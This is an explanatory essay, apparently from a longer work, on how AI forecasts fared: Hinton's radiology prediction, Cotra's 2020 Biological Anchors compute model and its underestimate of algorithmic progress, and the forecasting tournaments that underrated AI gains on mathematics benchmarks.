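Law and insurance also keep a doctor in the process. The FDA requires much more evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a physician, and many malpractice insurers cover a diagnosis only if a licensed physician has reviewed it. A hospital that let an algorithm sign reports could have to pay for the algorithm's errors itself.

Even an AI that read scans perfectly would do only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton admits that his picture of the work came from one former student, a doctor who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job where he only read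 scans. A reader's comment under Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work remotely and hardly speak to anyone, so 36 percent may be too low for the profession.

Hinton's other explanation is that demand for scans is elastic, so people want many more of them when they become cheaper or faster. This had happened before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT. No radiologists lost their jobs as a result. From 2000 to 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent. A reply to IDWick's post in March 2017 had suggested that cheaper reading might bring in enough extra scans to be "a wash for the job market".

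### How automation can leave employment unchanged

Suppose a hospital group employs 100 radiologists who spend 36 percent of their time reading scans, and AI halves the reading time. Each scan then takes 0.18 + 0.64 = 0.82 of the working time it did before, so 82 radiologists could do the same work. If the number of scans rises by 22 percent, the group needs all 100 again, and if it rises by 30 percent, about 107.

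If reading scans takes a share *s* of radiologists' working time and AI saves a fraction *r* of that reading time, employment stays level when the number of scans grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *sr*).

| Share of time spent reading | Reading time that AI saves | Radiologists needed for the same scans | Extra scans that keep all 100 employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Half | 82 | 22% |
| 36% | All | 64 | 56% |
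| 90% | Half | 55 | 82% |
| 90% | All | 10 | 900% |

The calculation assumes that the other work grows in step with the number of scans. If it grows more slowly, the group needs fewer people. If reading makes up 36 percent of the work, a rise in scans like that of 2000 to 2008 would offset even the complete automation of reading. The same rise would fall far short for someone like Hinton's former student, so Hinton's forecast was reasonable for the only radiologist he had in mind.

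None of this proves that AI caused the growth in radiology jobs. If about half of radiologists don't use AI, most of the growth probably has other causes.

### Capability without adoption

Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually exposed to AI, so the fact that they are still doing well should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. The comparison is only partly convincing because hospitals have mostly used AI as an assistant, and the employment figures are weak evidence of what would happen if it read scans alone. Adoption can be slow because the software isn't good enough, but regulation, insurance and habit can also slow the adoption of software that works well enough.

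Some hospital executives think that point has come. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists" immediately. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a page from Rad AI, which sells radiology software, reports a narrower claim by David Lubarsky, another hospital chief who was on a panel with Katz. He said that AI reads essentially negative scans of low-risk patients correctly 99.97 percent of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4 percent of the time and miss every cancer.

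Recent evidence on software reading scans on its own is mixed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, describes a large American study in which the AI's all-clears were highly reliable, but it would have called back more women overall than the radiologists did. Curtis Langlotz, one of the CheXNet researchers, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that people would not. Outside radiology departments, the FDA lets a program called IDx-DR screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. It may examine only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor.

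Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking purely about image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This defends his claim about capability fairly well, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if analysing images was nearly the whole job. He had begun to retreat from that position by 2017, when he told Mukherjee that radiologists would move from perceptual work to "far more cognitive things".

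In June 2026 he still expected AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases, but he gave no date and said he didn't know whether there would be fewer radiologists. In an earlier talk, summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three. That would turn his five years into fifteen and put the date at about 2031.

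## The 2020 forecast that dated advanced AI by computing power

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast a 50% chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by about 2050. Unlike Simon and Hinton, who had reasoned from what recent programs could do, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and then calculated when someone could afford it. One of her inputs, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training, came mainly from a study of six image-recognition models. Five years later, the available data suggested that she had set this rate far too low.

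*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) is usually called Biological Anchors, because it estimates the computation needed from comparisons with brains and evolution. Cotra warned that the 169-page draft might well contain errors and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as AGI, though Open Philanthropy notes that the framework can also be used to forecast AGI, and later critics mostly treat the two as one.

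### How much computation it would take

Computation here means the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to estimate the computation behind it. *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by the AI-trends research group Epoch AI, describes the six comparisons, or anchors, she used.

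Three of them start from the speed of the brain. Scott Alexander explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on his blog. A colleague of Cotra's had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Cotra took 10¹⁵ and multiplied it by ten, because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. At about ten FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the network), a model running at that speed would have 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs then gave a training requirement of roughly

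*H* × 10³⁰ FLOP,

where *H* is the "effective horizon" in seconds, or roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Cotra did not know which was closer to what transformative AI would need, so she used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 30,000 seconds, or nine hours, which gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

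The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one person's brain performs from birth to adulthood. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-3 used. Cotra thought this figure was implausibly low and raised it substantially. She was right to, since GPT-4 later used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without causing anything like an industrial revolution.

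The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ FLOP per second per animal, assuming that the average animal was a nematode worm. For the genome anchor, she gave the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and assumed a long horizon. Alexander points out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

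| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI and assume the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI lists a weight of 15 percent for the short horizon and 20 percent for the long horizon, while Alexander lists the reverse. In both versions, the weights of the three neural network anchors total 65 percent.

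### When someone could afford it

Cotra then projected three trends. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every two to three years, up to a total gain of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

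Under the medium-horizon anchor, the training run would have required 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷. If the requirement and the price of computing both halve every 2.5 years, each falls to about a thousandth of its 2020 level by 2045. The run then requires 3 × 10³¹ FLOP and a dollar buys 10²⁰, so the run costs about $300 billion. One percent of American GDP would be around $440 billion by then if the economy grew by 3 percent a year, so a project could afford it.

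Cotra did this for the whole range of possible requirements and combined the results using her weights. The model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The distribution was wide, with its middle 80 percent running from 2031 to some time after 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that these results had been close to her overall view at the time.

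### Effective compute and compound growth

Effective compute combines the trends by multiplying the computation used in training by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the largest AI experiments used 300,000 times more computation in 2018 than in 2012, and that algorithms had become 25 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper.

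If physical computation grows by a factor *h* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*, effective compute grows by *h* × *a*. A gap of *G* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) then closes in

*G* / log₁₀(*h* × *a*) years.

Suppose the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, and better hardware and higher spending together increase physical computation by a factor of 3.6 each year. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.7 and the gap closes in about 18 years, which is 2038 counting from 2020. If they improve by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 10.8 each year and the gap closes in about 12 years, in 2032.

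Cotra assumed slower growth after 2025 than in either case. If prices halve every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two years, physical computation grows by a factor of only about 1.9 a year.

| Yearly growth in physical computation | Algorithms improve 1.3 times a year | Algorithms improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 31 years | 16 years |
| 3.6 times | 18 years | 12 years |

With both slower rates, the gap closes in 2051, near Cotra's actual median. Changing only the algorithmic rate brings that date forward by 15 years.

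The table is only an illustration, because it assumes that growth never slows and leaves out Cotra's caps. Tripling every year for 12 years gives a gain of more than 300,000-fold, which is above even her highest cap. To get the full benefit of the faster rate, a forecaster would also have had to raise the cap.

### Where the algorithmic figure came from

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who measured how the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance fell over time. They chose the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five top-ranked labels included the correct one for 79.1 percent of test images. They trained later models until each matched that accuracy and counted the operations used. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown by a factor of 1.7 a year.

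This trend is based on six models, each the most efficient of its time. The result also depends somewhat on training choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown also looked at other tasks, on some of which progress had been much faster.

| Task | Time for efficiency to double | Gain per year |
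|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, AlexNet level | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Image recognition, level of a stronger 2015 network | 17 months | 1.6 times |
| Translation, over three years | 6 months | 4 times |
| Translation, over one year | 4 months | 8 times |
| Optimization software, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 times |

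Cotra assumed a slower rate than any measured in the table. Alexander quotes her reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the score. Nobody could do that for transformative AI, because nobody had built it. Transformative AI might also depend on progress in several partly separate areas, such as vision, language and motor control. Her adviser Paul Christiano had summarized an older study of six fields, in which the halving time ranged from 13 to 36 months.

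She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part than on any of the model's other main components. She expected many readers to want to change her numbers, some of them in the opposite direction.

Hernandez and Brown themselves thought their figure was probably an underestimate, because it counts only reductions in computation made after a system first reached a given level of performance and leaves out the reductions that made reaching it possible. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing network to match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo did.

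Little data supported either adjustment. But the translation results were in the paper Cotra used, and language models were the systems most likely to lead to transformative AI, so those results should at least have made her less sure of a rate as low as 1.3.

### Why the weak input was easy to miss

In 2022 Alexander used Cotra's published spreadsheet, which let readers change the inputs, to test how sensitive the forecast was to them. He raised the rate of algorithmic progress to roughly what Hernandez and Brown had measured, but he also slowed the fall in prices, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth and changed the weights on the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But because he made them all at once, the faster algorithms offset the other changes, and the test could not show how much each one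 mattered.

Two critics came closer. According to Alexander, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a model with many parts could in fact depend on only one or two of them, and noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices.

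Hobbhahn's criticism applies even though Cotra's forecast covers a wide range of dates. Most of that range came from uncertainty about how much computation transformative AI needs. If the model had also included uncertainty about the growth rates, it would have put more probability on both early and very late dates.

### The comparison with five years of data

Alexander's 2026 post compares the forecast with what happened, using data from Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with a threefold gain from algorithms. He writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected total growth of only 3.6-fold a year. He thinks they were close on spending and prices but badly wrong on algorithms, which improved by 200 percent a year rather than the 30 percent they expected.

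He credits the comparison to a 2025 report card by John Crox. The original appears to be *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a LessWrong post with slightly different figures. The post puts growth in effective compute at about 12 times a year, against 2.5 times in Davidson's model. Davidson added to Cotra's framework a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and his model originally predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy around 2040.

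The post's figures suggest that Davidson underestimated growth in physical computation about as badly as he did algorithmic progress. His settings imply growth of about 1.9 times a year, while Epoch AI found 4 to 5 times. Cotra's estimates for physical computation were more accurate. Her price trend of roughly 32 percent more computation per dollar each year is close to Epoch AI's 35 percent, and her forecast of $1 billion for the largest run in 2025 is not far from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million. A single bad input is therefore a better explanation for her model's error than for his.

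Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. In the original post, the new growth rates only move the date from 2040 to late 2034. Getting to about 2030 also requires reducing the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The post gets the lower figure by assuming that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, then calculating how much larger a system would have to be to automate all of them. This change alone would move the date to 2032. The post describes it as more debatable than the new growth rates and notes that the share of automated tasks is hard to establish from evidence.

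By the model's own method, a date in the 2050s looks too late given the better data, but those data alone don't move the forecast to 2030.

### How fast algorithms are improving now

Even the threefold figure is uncertain. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold depending on the task, so no single rate is right for all of AI. Progress was slow on tasks where researchers had already made the easy improvements and fast where there was still a lot of room to improve. Matching AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, which would explain why a trend based on it underestimated progress in the most advanced systems.

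*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* also notes that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than computation, and that an improvement for one generation of models may not help the next. Such improvements may not even act as a simple multiplier on computation, in which case effective compute is the wrong measure. On the other hand, training models to reason at length might have raised the growth in algorithmic efficiency from threefold a year to tenfold or more. With tenfold growth, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would close in under eight years instead of twelve.

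### Whether the biological comparisons mean anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method altogether in a 2021 essay. He argued that we can't infer how much computation an AI would need from the amount used by brains or evolution, because engineers would build it differently. Alexander illustrates the problem with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon.

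Cotra responded to this kind of doubt by using several anchors and weighting them. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a LessWrong post that defends Yudkowsky, argues that averaging works only if the guesses have some connection with the truth. In that case, if an estimate multiplies five rough guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of four to five. The post treats the nematodes as a warning sign because the computation in worms' brains has no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved.

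Alexander replies that the extreme anchors hardly matter because they balance each other. The forecast barely changes if you keep only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days. The LessWrong post compares this to an economist whose lowest growth forecast assumes the Second Coming and whose highest assumes that generous aliens arrive. The two might balance, but a prime minister would still doubt the forecasts in between.

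Yudkowsky's side has the stronger argument here. Showing that a forecast survives without its strangest parts does not show that the rest is sound. The anchors matter less, though, the faster effective compute grows, because an error in the compute requirement then shifts the forecast date by fewer years. The lowest and highest medians are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take 34 years to grow by that much at 2.4 times a year, which is roughly what Cotra's later assumptions imply, and less than 13 years at 10.8 times a year.

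People who agreed with the model's structure could also get very different dates from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised the model highly, recalls putting in his own numbers at the time and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start from an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo said working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

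### A bound or a best guess

Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, had explained the method to general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He replied to Yudkowsky that the report was a way to bound timelines, not to pinpoint a date. His reply has some merit. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, and if researchers find a better route, transformative AI will come sooner. The date when brute force becomes affordable is therefore a rough upper limit.

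Cotra saw reasons to treat her 2050 median as an upper limit. She also saw reasons to treat it as a lower limit, since regulation or some other obstacle could delay AI even after the computation was affordable. She decided to use it as a central estimate, which makes it less convincing to defend the forecast by saying that readers were wrong to take 2050 as her best guess.

Yudkowsky also argued that the forecast's dates were too late. *Bio Anchors*, a repost of Alexander's 2022 review, summarizes his argument that a new paradigm could make AI much easier to build within a few years, as had happened several times before. Alexander wrote in 2026 that no such shift had occurred, although he gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting earlier dates. The LessWrong post disagrees, attributing much of the recent progress to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. A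 commenter objected that this approach soon costs more than hiring people and has added much less than the growth in training. Whether test-time compute counts as a new paradigm is partly a matter of definition, but its omission is a real gap in Cotra's model, which measures only training.

### What nobody can score yet

The forecast's inputs for 2020 to 2025 can be checked, but it is too early to check its median date for transformative AI, 2052. Transformative AI had not arrived by October 2026 and could still arrive in that year. Alexander says the headline date was about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, and he says himself that 2030 "matches the current vibes". Those forecasts may be better informed, but they could also be wrong, and the median expert in one 2026 survey still said 2050.

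Cotra's model gave about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, so an arrival that early would not by itself be strong evidence that the model was wrong. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

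## Forecasters who expected AI to learn mathematics more slowly

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, in July 2025. In 2022, a group of people with strong forecasting records had put the chance of this happening so early at 2.3 percent, and a group of AI experts had put it at 8.6 percent. Unlike Simon and Hinton, who had expected too much too soon, these forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. Some of them had cited the failed predictions of earlier optimists as a reason to expect slow progress.

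### How the tournament worked

The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, biological risk and nuclear weapons. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions correlated with particular views about the distant future.

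The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes four stages in which participants revised their forecasts and arguments, partly in teams. Each team summarized its main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good ones. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Participants made their last changes by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

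By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, contest problems without multiple-choice options | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
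| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the first three tests, the forecasters had to predict the best score. If the percentages are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, all three scores fell inside each group's 90 percent interval, though near the top of it for the superforecasters on MATH and MMLU. The olympiad result fell outside the interval only for the superforecasters. On that reading, they erred more by expecting too little progress than by giving ranges that were too narrow.

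The olympiad result surprised people inside the industry too. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published shortly before the contest, said that no AI had yet earned a gold-medal score. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that three people at OpenAI had made "a long bet" on the contest only a few months earlier. Their model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. OpenAI arranged the grading itself, and the three former medallists who did it had to agree on every score.

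*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, in which he recalls a forecast he made in 2021 as a doctoral student. He predicted that AI would score 30 percent on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. AI passed 30 percent within about a year of his forecast.

### The warning from MATH

Wei made that forecast for his adviser, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, who also paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and other benchmarks. In 2021 the forecasters expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be 12.7 percent. The actual best was 50.3 percent, achieved by a language model called Minerva, which had just raised the record from about 7 percent.

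The tournament was already under way when the news about Minerva came out, and the superforecasters missed it. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that their first-round forecasts for 2024 gave only a 5 percent chance that two more years of work would raise the record from 50 percent to above 55 percent. They raised their forecasts before the end of the tournament, and one participant cited Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

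In August 2023 Steinhardt compared the tournament's final forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The Metaculus crowd gave a 25 percent chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50 percent chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15 percent for MATH and 30 percent for MMLU. If the tournament's forecasts were well calibrated and Metaculus was right, each of these chances should have been about 5 percent.

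The experts did better than the superforecasters, despite giving narrower ranges, because their ranges were centred on higher scores. The experts' median for MATH was 80 percent, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7 percent. His 95th percentile was higher, at 97.5 percent instead of 95, and the Metaculus forecast gave only a 7 percent chance that the score would exceed it. He credits his practice at calibration for leaving more room for high scores. This comparison used one set of forecasts to judge another. The institute's later scoring is more favourable to the tournament, since it suggests that the real scores landed just below the superforecasters' limits.

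### The arguments for slow progress

The teams' written summaries help explain the low forecasts, though the ones Hadshar quotes are about timelines, catastrophic risk and computing costs, not MATH or the olympiad.

Several teams relied on the poor record of AI forecasting. One contrasted people who extrapolated from the past year or two with people who took a "long view" and remembered about 75 years of overoptimistic predictions. Another wrote that AI experts had erred towards "extreme optimism". This was true of the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, but most of those were about machines with general human-level ability. They are weak evidence of how much a contest score will rise in two years, and recent forecasts of that kind had tended to be too pessimistic.

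Other forecasters expected the last part of the problem to be the hardest, as with driverless cars, where one team thought the first 90 percent had taken about 10 percent of the work. This argument is good for cars, which must almost never fail, but weaker for a contest in which a competitor can win gold while missing one of the six problems.

Some teams doubted that larger models would keep improving, because developers might run out of training data or need a new method. One team pointed out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so nobody can tell from the data when it will bend. That uncertainty is a reason to give wide forecast ranges, but it doesn't show that the bend is near. Forecasters who assume it is near will underestimate progress whenever the trend continues.

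Underestimating training budgets was another source of error. On a question about the most expensive training run, forecasters at the low end expected less than $40 million in 2024 and less than $110 million in 2030. They argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million and that spending could not keep growing as it had. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost $400 million to train. Forecasters who expected such small budgets had good reason to expect slow progress on benchmarks too.

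The same summaries also included arguments for faster progress. One team noted that machine learning had recently reached milestones sooner than expected. Another admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". The forecasters gave this evidence too little weight.

Discussion also brought the superforecasters' estimates closer together. The spread of their median estimates for the date of advanced AI, which the tournament defined by four tests, shrank by 38 percent during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35 percent. Good arguments may have persuaded the superforecasters, or they may have deferred to one another. Either way, their final forecasts were less independent than their first ones.

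### Simple trends and climate technology

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly outperform the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

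The simple rules did as well as they did partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have worked for AI. A straight line through the MATH record before Minerva would have missed the jump to 50 percent, and a line drawn just after it, adding 43 points a year, would have passed 100 percent within two years.

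It would be easy to conclude that the forecasters were pessimists about technology. Their forecasts for climate technology went wrong in the other direction.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

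The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, so general pessimism can't explain why they underestimated AI progress. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This is a reason not to treat the AI result as proof that experts forecast better. They may just be more hopeful about the technologies they work on.

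### How much four misses can prove

If the four AI outcomes were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would occur, and multiplying the experts' would give about 1 in 500. Odds that low would be overwhelming evidence against both groups' forecasts.

But better language models improve scores on all four tests at once. If that alone determined the results, the chance of all four outcomes implied by the forecasts would be 2.3 percent (1 in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent (1 in 12) for the experts. The right figure for each group lies between this one and the figure that treats the four outcomes as independent, probably closer to this one. The results are still substantial evidence that the superforecasters were too confident, but only moderate evidence that the experts were. The 38 questions also included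 other measures of AI progress, and any group of forecasters will look worse if we count only its most surprising results.

In *Language models surprised us* (2023), Ajeya Cotra reviewed forecasting competitions from 2021 and 2022 and concluded that machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most others had underestimated the progress of language models.

The errors matter most for forecasts that nobody can score yet. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 (90 percent interval 2035 to 2120), and the AI experts' was 2046 (2029 to 2100). The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9 percent, though only five of them answered. When the institute put some of the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030 fell from her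 8 percent to about 3 percent.

The tournament gives little reason to infer from the superforecasters' errors on MATH and the olympiad that they are also wrong about the risks of the coming century. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on those risks.

### FrontierMath and a second round of forecasts

As AI systems mastered the older mathematics tests, researchers needed harder ones. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in 2024, with problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. In 2025 it added an even harder set, Tier 4.

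The Forecasting Research Institute included FrontierMath in its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. The tournament had been a single event, but LEAP surveys the same people every month for three years, so the institute can track how their views change and compare those views with events. The 339 experts consist of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

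Only 23 percent of the LEAP experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In general, the experts' forecasts hardly differed by profession. The superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they didn't, they usually expected less progress.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined the panel in August 2025. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23 percent at the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent a year earlier. Both forecasts were too low, although they were higher than most people's.

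Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in showing that others underestimated AI. But he also criticizes his own forecasts, which he describes as rushed. He had seen progress speed up in 2024 but didn't know whether this would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new trend.

### Errors in the problem set

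The FrontierMath scores of 2025 and 2026 aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the new Tier 4, compared with a best score of about 5 percent on the original set in July 2025.

A correct answer to a faulty problem can be marked wrong, so part of the rise in scores may come from correcting the problems. If, in the extreme case, every faulty problem had been impossible to get right, a system that scored 40 percent overall would have solved 40 of the 58 sound problems in every hundred, or 69 percent. The improvement from the end of 2025 to September 2026 would then have been from 69 to 94 percent, rather than from 40 to 94.

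The errors in the test don't make the low forecasts any more accurate. If the errors had been that serious, AI would have been even further ahead of Todd's 32 percent at the end of 2025 than it seemed. But a forecaster has to anticipate errors in the test as well as predict how capable the systems will be. Someone who thought an AI was very likely to score 97 percent on the original problems might have lost the bet even if an AI had solved every problem correctly.

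### Why scores rise slowly and then quickly

Todd gives a second reason for his low forecasts. He hadn't appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, and much larger than going from 10 to 12. To see why, it helps to convert scores to odds. A system that solves a share *p* of the problems has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*) on a randomly chosen one, and its log-odds are

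ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

When the system's score rises from 2 to 4 percent, its odds of solving a problem roughly double, from 1 success for every 49 failures to 1 for every 24.

| Rise in score | Points gained | Odds multiplied by | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
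| 80% to 90% | 10 | 2.25 | 0.81 |

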